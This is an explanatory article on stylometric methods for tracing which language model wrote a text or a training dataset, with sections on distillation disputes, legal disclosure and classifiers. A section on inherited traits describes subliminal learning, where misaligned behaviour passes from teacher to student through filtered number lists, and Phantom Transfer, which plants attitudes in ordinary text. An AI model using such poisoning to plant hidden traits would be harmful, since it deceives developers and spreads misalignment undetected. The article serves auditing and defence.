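# Tracing which AI model wrote a piece of training data from its style

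## What it means to trace text to the model that wrote it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ measurably in how they write. One uses more bulleted lists, another more em dashes, and they also differ less visibly in how often they use ordinary words like "the" and "but". Researchers use these differences to work out which model wrote a text, called its source model. Because developers often train new models on text from older ones, the same differences can also help trace where a model's training data came from.

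An auditor, here anyone who investigates these origins from outside, may ask who wrote a particular text, which models wrote a dataset, or whose outputs trained a model.

The evidence available depends on what is being traced. With a single text, the auditor usually has only the words, without the prompt, the settings or any record of the service that produced it. A dataset supplies thousands or millions of texts, so clues too weak to identify the source of any one text can add up. If several models and some humans contributed, the answer has to be a set of proportions. Someone asking whose outputs trained a model rarely sees the training data, but can at least prompt the finished model and read its answers. Sometimes they can also read the probabilities it assigns to words. In the best case they have a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the same model from before the suspected training,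 and can measure what changed.

The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, and black-box access allows only queries. Outsiders have only black-box access to most commercial models. An auditor with a single text of unknown origin has even less, because they cannot ask its source for a second sample.

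### How a model writes, and what it absorbs in training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 entries or more. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "The results were", one model might give "mixed" a probability of 12% and another 7%. A single draw tells an observer almost nothing about which model made it, but over thousands of draws the gap shows up as a difference in frequency.

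Training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token in the training text by lowering the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log P$ over those tokens. Pretraining does this on a huge body of mostly web text. Supervised fine-tuning then does it on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. Supervised fine-tuning is part of post-training, the stage in which developers shape how the model responds to users.

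This procedure doesn't separate a text's subject from its author's style, so a model learns both. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on books by one of eight authors, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, and then measured each model's loss on books it had not seen. For every author, the model trained on that author's other books had the lowest loss in all ten repetitions. Vocabulary and subject matter account for some of this. But when the team replaced everything except function words such as "the" and "of" with a placeholder, the method still reliably identified five of the eight authors.

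Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the form that concerns auditors most, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The student then learns the teacher's turns of phrase along with its answers, whether or not the developer wants it to.

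Detection determines only whether a machine wrote a text, while attribution names the source. Verification tests one named suspect and returns a yes or a no. According to Liu and colleagues, it can go wrong by accepting an unrelated source (a false match) or by rejecting the true one (a false miss). Even an accurate detector can't answer any of the three audit questions, because they already assume that a machine wrote the text. The survey also distinguishes fingerprints, which are unintended regularities, from watermarks, which a developer deliberately adds and later checks with a key.

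### Measuring style with Burrows's Delta

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting its features, is much older than language models. One of its standard tools is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002 and tried out on English Restoration verse. Programming Historian, a site of tutorials for humanities scholars, sets out the procedure in steps. The analyst gathers texts by all the candidates and lists the commonest words, which are mostly function words that depend little on topic. For each word $i$ the analyst then works out its frequency $p_i$ in each candidate's writing, and the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that frequency across the collection. The z-score expresses a frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean:

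$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts over the $n$ chosen words, and the candidate with the lowest Delta is the likeliest author:

$$\Delta(X, Y) = \frac{|z_1(X) - z_1(Y)| + \dots + |z_n(X) - z_n(Y)|}{n}$$

where $z_i(X)$ is the z-score of word $i$ in text $X$.

Suppose an auditor has a disputed text and two candidate models, A and B. The invented figures below give uses per 1,000 words, with the mean and standard deviation taken from a larger collection of texts by many models.

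| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 5 | 54 | 55 | 48 |
| and | 28 | 4 | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| but | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |

For "the", the disputed text has a z-score of (54 − 50) / 5 = 0.8. Model A's is 1.0 and Model B's is −0.4, so the text lies 0.2 from A and 1.2 from B. Its distances from A and B are 1.0 and 0.5 for "and", and 1.5 and 0.5 for "but". Delta is the average of the three distances, which is 0.90 for Model A and about 0.73 for Model B, so the auditor would name B.

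Raw counts would have given the opposite result. The plain differences add up to 6.5 for A and 8.5 for B, because "the" is so common that it outweighs the other words. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a rare word whose frequency varies little, such as "but". Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that the mean makes no difference, because it cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another.

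Three words are far too few; Burrows used 150. Without "but", the attribution flips, with A at 0.60 and B at 0.85. According to the tutorial, if a small change in the number of words changes the attribution, the test offers no meaningful evidence in that case.

Delta can give the correct answer by a very small margin. The tutorial applies it, using 30 words, to number 64 of the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of 1787–88 in defence of the US Constitution. Historians credit that essay to John Jay, and Jay has the lowest score, 1.535. But a group of papers disputed between Hamilton and Madison scores 1.537. The method selects the lowest score however small the margin, and the formula doesn't indicate when a margin is too small to trust.

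*A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (Stein and Argamon, 2006) shows that choosing the author with the lowest Delta amounts to choosing the most probable author, provided that each word's frequency varies independently of the others and that the authors' frequencies spread out in similar ways. The paper concludes that analysts should apply Delta only to texts of one well-defined type. An auditor comparing a disputed essay with chat replies from the candidate models would have trouble meeting that condition.

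The method also works on machine-written text when the texts are comparable. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Delta to the 100 most common words in short stories by people and by three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. All the stories continued the same two openings. Each model's stories clustered tightly, while the human stories were scattered, with a few GPT-3.5 stories among them. Two openings are a narrow basis for generalizing, but sharing them makes it less likely that differences in topic produced the clusters.

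### When the true author is not on the list

*Stylometry and the Voice of Hildegard* compares authorship attribution to a police line-up, since the analyst picks the most likely author from a set of candidates. The candidate pool is the list of models an auditor considers. Attribution is closed-set if the true source is certain to be in the pool and open-set if it may not be. If the source is missing from the pool, a method that always picks the closest candidate will name the wrong model.

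*Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* (Hoover, 2004) recounts how Burrows tried Delta on 32 long poems, half by poets in his set and half by outsiders. Delta named the right poet for fifteen of the insiders' poems, and its scores correctly placed fifteen of the outsiders' poems outside the set. Hoover then ran his own trials on American novels from around 1900. With the best choices of words, Delta matched 19 of 20 novels to the right author in a pool of 22, but some novels by outsiders got lower scores, meaning closer matches, than some by insiders. He judged Delta better at suggesting the right author than at ruling out the wrong ones.

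Stein and Argamon's remedy is to have the method abstain, returning "unknown", when its confidence falls below a threshold. However, a strict threshold also discards some correct answers. Real audits are nearly always open-set because new models appear every month, companies keep some of their own unreleased, and a text may come from a fine-tuned variant that no outsider has sampled.

### Why models have fingerprints

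None of this would work if models trained on much the same internet converged on the same prose. Several things stop that from happening.

Training data is the most obvious influence on a model's style. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training (2024)* trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, to tell several public web datasets apart. Given text generated by models that had each learned from one of those datasets, the classifier could often identify the right dataset.

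Post-training adds more stylistic differences between models. *The Last Fingerprint (2026)* found that Llama models produced no em dashes in its tests, DeepSeek V3 produced many, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced very few. The paper argues that similar pretraining data should have led to similar rates, so the differences must come from post-training. That is plausible, but companies also differ in other ways, and outsiders can't vary one factor at a time. If so, a company can remove such a fingerprint in its next release. Some effects of post-training are also common to many models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs (2026)* found that post-training moves output away from human style and toward text that detectors recognise as machine-made. This shared shift is more useful for detecting AI text than for identifying which model wrote it.

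In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether text can still be traced to the model that wrote it when the models share the same training data. They gave models the opening characters of a million web pages to continue, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each continuation. They began with six public pretrained models, then trained their own on the same 100 billion tokens, removing one difference between the models after another.

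| What differed between the models | Texts attributed correctly | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (six public models) | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size only | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate only | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Random seed only | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights only | 39.9% | 33.3% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which here set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. So three models with the same design, the same data and nearly the same benchmark scores still wrote text that could be told apart because of their random seeds. The effect also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, where a different data order alone let the classifier reach 40.3%.

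These margins are small, and they shrank when Suzuki and colleagues trained the models for longer, up to a trillion tokens. An accuracy of 39.9%, against 33.3% for guessing, is close to useless for a single text but may be useful for a dataset. If one of the three models wrote a thousand independent texts, and the classifier's errors split evenly, the classifier would attribute about 399 texts to the right model and about 300 to each of the others, a lead of nearly four standard deviations. Still, the drop from 85% suggests that most of the difference between public models comes from data and design choices, and a little from chance.

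The seed also leaves a trace inside the model. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random tokens to untrained models and found that the models predicted some tokens far more often than an even spread over the vocabulary would give. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the most common prediction was token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with another. They traced this to the network's layers, which squeeze the internal representations of quite different inputs toward a single direction determined by the seed, so tokens aligned with that direction score highly whatever the input. The strength of the bias depends on the architecture. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, the most common token made up less than 0.1% of predictions.

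Many of the same researchers had already used this to test whether one model descends from another. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) feeds two models the same random inputs, finds the output positions that both score lowest, and checks whether the models rank the inputs alike at those positions. After training, a model's correlation with its untrained original is only about 0.006, but that is still higher than unrelated models would show. In the main experiment, which used four seeds, every trained model matched its own starting point at a significance level of 0.01, and none matched another seed's, even when the training data and its order were identical.

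SeedPrints needs logits or internal states, so an auditor with only text cannot use it. It also tests only whether one model's weights were derived from another's. There is no reason to expect it to link a teacher to a student that started from its own random weights and learned only from the teacher's text, so any link between those two would have to be found in their style.

It therefore matters how finely style separates related models. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) found that models in one family often share a fingerprint. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA resembled the 65-billion-parameter version, and a detector trained on one model's text easily recognised its relatives but struggled with unrelated models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) still found detectable fingerprints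 in distilled models, and even in LoRA adaptations (small add-on weight updates) of a single base model. An auditor can still identify a distilled student, but partly by features of its own, so its text may not closely match its teacher's even when it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

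## Why auditors want to know which model wrote training data

Auditors mostly look for the model that wrote training data to enforce a developer's terms of use, check a legal disclosure, find out whether a model trained on the data has inherited unwanted behaviour, or keep machine-written text out of a corpus. How strong a stylistic match has to be depends on the purpose. A company about to accuse a rival in public needs much better evidence than an engineer deciding which web pages to leave out of a training run.

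### Enforcing terms of use

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object when competitors do it without permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prohibits this in its usage policy and terms of service. A developer can check its own logs for signs that a competitor collected its model's outputs, but it usually has to infer that the competitor trained on them, because the training happens on someone else's computers.

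In its first public accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic based the accusation on accounts and traffic, not style. It matched IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case fitted the public profiles of senior staff. It also saw variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

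If the logs contain what Anthropic reports, they are good evidence of who was asking, but weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade other answers against a rubric so that the scores could serve as a training signal. A student model trained that way would have learned something from Claude, but an auditor would probably find little of Claude's style in it, because a score contains no prose.

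Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusation to seven companies. Several had sought Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Conduct alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
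| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded requests from users of certain coding tools and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
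| SenseTime | not given | not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest exchanges |

Anthropic reported that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period and showed customers the replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Someone sampling Kimi through that service to compare its style with Claude's could have been reading Claude's own prose. A close match would then show only that the service had forwarded the request, not how Kimi was trained. Where a company publishes its model's weights, an auditor can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machine.

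Account evidence is less useful for tracing SenseTime's purchases. If a reseller logged ordinary customers' conversations and sold them, the original traffic would point to those customers and the reseller rather than SenseTime. Shared accounts also make attribution harder, since some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In such cases, the transcripts or the model trained on them may provide the only link that an outsider can test.

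The other detailed company account is OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to write it out in plain text. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Outsiders can't check that attribution because OpenAI cited no technical evidence for it and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

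According to ASIS International, a White House memo in April 2026 alleged that campaigns based in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by companies based in China. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They also listed the models they believe each company distilled, which is the kind of finding a stylistic audit would aim for.

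Parts of those lists are questionable. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a dozen or so American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released later versions under the V3 name, so the error may be in the dates rather than the models. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive open licence, so training on its output would not obviously break any terms. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. In its September account, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it described attempts on Fable only by Zhipu. Both accounts could be true, but nobody can test an accusation about training unless it specifies the versions of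 the student and teacher models.

Most of the published replies came from the Chinese government. The Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China had also rejected the claims about Kimi K3 in July, insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). That month, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claims and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before it published its story on K3.

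In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that its web crawl had picked up many pages containing answers by OpenAI models, which could innocently explain any resemblance. It is hard to tell from a stylistic match whether a developer picked up another model's outputs by accident or collected them through a campaign of fraudulent accounts.

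There is also disagreement about how much distillation helps. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the gains are uneven. A lab without its own training pipeline for some skill can improve quickly by distilling the leading model, but most distillation is benign use of a model to process and refine existing data. If so, the number of exchanges with a teacher model is a poor guide to how much it influenced the student.

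Errors do fairly little harm when a developer is defending its service. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company now restricts how customers can edit the conversation around Claude's reasoning, and uses classifiers to block attempts to extract that reasoning. 许 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes a test of how much the reasoning helps distillers. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

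The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a million innocent requests would lead to 1,000 wrongful blocks. These blocks are a nuisance, especially since customers can be charged for them, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but a customer can rephrase a request and try again. A company wrongly accused of theft has no such easy remedy. The accuser needs evidence about that particular company, which a low average error rate does not provide.

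### Checking a legal disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. In its section on synthetic data, providers state whether they used AI to create training data, or had someone else do so, including by distillation. If so, they should name the general-purpose models that generated the data, where those models are on the market. Companies that publish their models' weights must still provide the summary. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

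California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets. They must state whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to name the model that produced the data.

An auditor checking a European summary is therefore testing whether it lists every source of one model's training data, however little each contributed. This is hard to determine from style, because a source that wrote half a percent of the fine-tuning examples should arguably be listed but might leave no measurable trace. Finding no trace would therefore not confirm that the summary is complete.

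A positive finding is also ambiguous, because the synthetic data section covers data that the provider made or commissioned. Crawled text belongs under web scraping, even if a model wrote it, and third-party datasets have their own section. A company that bought transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, could argue that it reported them correctly without mentioning Claude in the synthetic data section.

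Stylistic evidence is more useful here for deciding which providers to question than for justifying a fine. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider, and those should identify the model that wrote the data more reliably than any classifier. A false alarm at this stage means some paperwork for the company. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a regulator would want records before imposing one.

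### Finding out what a model has inherited

A model trained on another model's output can acquire traits from it that nobody would find by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

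More worryingly, the method also transmitted harmful behaviour. The team used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They again kept only number lists, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The researchers also asked language models to look for the hidden traits in the data, but the models did not find them reliably.

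In these experiments, the trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. Number lists written by GPT-4.1 nano, for example, did not pass the trait to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers understood to share their initial weights.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\varepsilon \Delta_T$. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by roughly $\varepsilon J \Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step toward copying the teacher's output, using squared error as the loss, its weights move in the direction

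$$\Delta_S = \varepsilon J^{\top} J \Delta_T$$

Taking the dot product with the teacher's own movement gives

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \varepsilon \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the models start from different weights, each has its own $J$, the right-hand side is no longer a square, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers a single small step in which the student is trained on the teacher's full numerical output. In practice, students take many steps and are usually trained only on sampled text, so the argument makes the experimental result less surprising but doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

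*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the transfer between teacher and student to a few tokens at which teachers with different biases would have chosen differently. Masking those tokens in the student's training largely removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts often did too. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to plant attitudes in ordinary text, and reported that the attack worked across different models and survived the paraphrasing of every example. Ordinary text can carry a trait in more ways than lists of numbers can, so the mechanism may be different. Either way, using a different base model from the teacher's gives some reassurance that a student is safe, but doesn't prove it.

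For this purpose, an auditor needs to know which model was the teacher and whether it shares a base model with the student. The auditor may not need the exact version at first. A method that can only narrow the source to a family of models, as McGovern and colleagues' detectors often did, could be enough to show that a dataset deserves closer attention. An auditor with access to the weights could then use a test like SeedPrints to check whether the two models have a common origin.

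If an auditor wrongly suspects that a dataset came from a related model, the developer runs some extra safety tests, but if the auditor misses a real link, a trait that no content filter can detect may pass into the next model. So a low threshold for suspicion makes sense. Developers who generate training data with their own earlier models may be the most exposed, because those models often share a base with the new one, but they should also have a record of the link.

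### Keeping unwanted synthetic text out of a corpus

Web pages that developers collect for pretraining now include a good deal of model output, as DeepSeek acknowledged. Some developers want to limit it, partly because of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on model output. They usually need to detect only whether a model wrote a given page or document, because they want to exclude model-written text regardless of which model produced it.

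Individual mistakes also matter least in filtering. In an invented example, a crawl contains 900,000 pages by people and 100,000 by models, and a filter catches 90% of the model pages but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It removes 90,000 model pages and 18,000 human pages, cutting the share of model text from 10% to about 1.1%. Many developers would accept that result, provided the discarded human pages were not all of one kind, such as writing by people using a second language. The same output would be a poor basis for accusing people of using a model, because one in six of the flagged pages had a human author.

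Identifying the source model is useful when a developer objects to training on text from some models but not others. A company might keep text by a model whose licence allows training and drop text by one whose terms forbid it. Because of the subliminal learning results, it might also want to remove text by an untrustworthy model related to the one it is training, while worrying less about text from unrelated models. Both uses require the company to identify the source of each page, working from short texts that people may have edited, and to consider every model whose users post on the web.

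## Training a classifier to name the source model

Burrows's Delta puts word frequencies on a common scale and weights every word equally, whereas a classifier learns its weights from examples. An auditor collects texts by known models, and a training algorithm gives more weight to the features that best separate those models. The auditor can then run the classifier on texts of unknown origin.

Several research teams have built classifiers that pick the right model out of five more than 95% of the time. But they mostly measured this accuracy on text similar to their training data, and it can drop substantially when the prompts, language or model versions change.

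### Collecting and splitting the text

The auditor starts with the candidate pool, because a classifier, like Delta, can't name a source that isn't in it. The pool also has to be up to date. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on text from the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on the three newer ones. All ten methods lost accuracy, even though they only had to name the family, and the five strongest lost between 15 and 29 percentage points. An auditor can sometimes add new models without starting again. *FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended a classifier for 20 models to newly released ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Phi-4, with a small number of labelled samples, and reached an average accuracy of 95% on them.

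Every candidate then answers the same prompts, so that the classifier can't use the subject of a text to identify its source. If the auditor instead took Claude's text from a programming forum and GPT's from a cookery site, the classifier could score almost perfectly by labeling all code as Claude's, and it would then attribute to Claude any program that GPT wrote. The prompts should also resemble the ones behind the disputed text, as far as the auditor can guess them.

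The auditor will rarely know the sampling settings behind a disputed text, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. This probably matters little, because the settings affect the text less than the choice of model does. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, had one Llama model answer prompts under four common sampling methods and trained a classifier to tell the results apart. It never got more than 60% right on any pair, where guessing would give 50%. The settings leave some trace, since a classifier that had to choose among five temperatures was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

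The auditor next splits the answers into a training set and a test set, and has to keep all the answers to a prompt in the same set. Otherwise a test answer may have a near-duplicate in the training set, written by the same model for the same prompt. The classifier can then name the right model by matching the content, and its score will be too high.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, measured how much a classifier's score depends on whether the same statements appear in both training and testing. Models analysed 55 political statements five times each, and the classifier attributed each analysis to one of four commercial models or to a group of open models. The metric was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each model's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are right. The score was 0.996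 when analyses of the same statement could appear in both the training and test sets, 0.991 when each statement appeared in only one set, and 0.978 on 24 new statements.

That is a small loss, but these models had strong habits on this task. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly wrote that a claim was "not verifiable as stated". Where models differ only slightly, near-duplicates could account for much more of the score.

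The same rule applies to anything else the auditor computes from the text. A classifier that counts words needs a vocabulary and an average frequency for each word, and both have to come from the training set alone. If they come from all the texts, information about the test texts leaks into training.

### Four kinds of feature

A classifier can't work on raw text, so the auditor turns each answer into a list of numbers called features. Modarres and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of features. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. They split the prompts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

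| Features | What they record | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | Counts of sentences, paragraphs, headings, list items and punctuation marks | 52.4% |
| Grammar and function words | Variety of vocabulary, word length, share of function words, part-of-speech n-grams | 60.7% |
| Words and character runs | Single words, word pairs, runs of three to five characters | 80.1% |
| Meaning embeddings | 1,536 numbers that represent the content of the text | 66.0% |
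| All four together | | 81.4% |

Layout and length features describe how a model arranges an answer. They take little compute and are surprisingly informative for chat models. Sun and colleagues replaced all the words in answers by five chat models with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as bold text, headings and lists, and a classifier still named the right model 73.1% of the time. For four base models, which have had no post-training, accuracy was only 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most formatting habits therefore seem to come from post-training, as em dashes probably do. Formatting features are also the easiest to lose, because a website may strip them or a user may ask for plain text.

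A program called a tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and the grammar features count runs of these labels, called part-of-speech n-grams. "The quick answer" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, which is an n-gram of length three. "A broken window" gets the same labels, so these features capture sentence form but not subject matter. Other measures in this group include the share of pronouns and the proportion of the vocabulary that appears only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the function words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models that Sun and colleagues tested.

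Word and character features record which words a model chose. Modarres and colleagues gave each word or character run a weight called TF–IDF, which is high when the item is frequent in one answer and rare across the collection. A common version is

$$\text{weight} = (1 + \ln f)\left(1 + \ln \frac{N}{d}\right)$$

where $f$ is the number of times the item occurs in the answer, $N$ is the number of answers and $d$ is the number of answers that contain it. In an invented collection of 5,000 answers, suppose "certainly" appears in 100 of them and twice in the answer at hand. Its weight is about 8.3. A word like "the", used 20 times here but present in every answer, has a weight of about 4.0.

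These features alone were almost as accurate as all four kinds together, and other evidence also suggests that classifiers rely mostly on vocabulary. Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and formatting from answers by the five chat models and put the words in random order. Accuracy fell only from 97.1% on the original text to 88.9%. When they shuffled the letters instead, it fell to 39.1%. But word features also reflect the topic, so the same-prompts rule matters most for them.

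A meaning embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It can register that one model tends to give examples while another gives warnings, even if the wording differs. But the largest differences between embeddings come from the question, which has nothing to do with the source. Modarres and colleagues removed this shared part by taking the average embedding of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracting it from each one:

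$$e'_{p,m} = e_{p,m} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_{p,j}$$

Here $e_{p,m}$ is the embedding of model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$, and $K$ is the number of candidates. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, higher than with all four kinds of ordinary feature.

The researchers treat this as a diagnostic because it needs every candidate model's answer to the same prompt, which someone with only a single text of unknown origin can't get. An auditor with a fine-tuning dataset may be able to get those answers, since such data usually keeps each prompt next to its answer. The auditor could have the candidates answer the prompts and subtract the average. Nobody in these studies tried this, and it would cost something to run, but it looks like a practical use for the idea.

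Adding the other three kinds of feature to words and character runs gained only 1.3 points, so the groups must contain mostly the same information. The extra features help more on paraphrased text.

### Fitting the classifier

Modarres and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For each candidate model $k$ it computes a score from the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$s_k = b_k + w_{k,1}x_1 + \dots + w_{k,n}x_n$$

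Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier names the candidate with the highest one. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constants $b$ to raise the probability of the right answer on the training texts. The auditor also adds a penalty on large weights, because a classifier with many features relative to its training answers could otherwise fit those answers perfectly using coincidences and then do badly on new ones. Modarres and colleagues had up to 10,000 word and character features but only about 5,100 training answers in each round.

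Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on TF–IDF features of single words and word pairs. Its weights show which phrases count towards each model. The phrases that counted most towards ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". An auditor can use a list like this to defend an attribution and to catch mistakes, such as a classifier that relies on a company's name.

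More complicated classifiers do better, though sometimes only slightly. Modarres and colleagues got 82.0% with a small neural network on the same combined features, up from 81.4%. Larger gains come from networks that learn their own features. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLM2vec, a pretrained network that turns text into embeddings, to name the source model. It reached 97.1% on the five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). On text without punctuation or formatting, it reached 95.1%, compared with 85.5% for the logistic regression.

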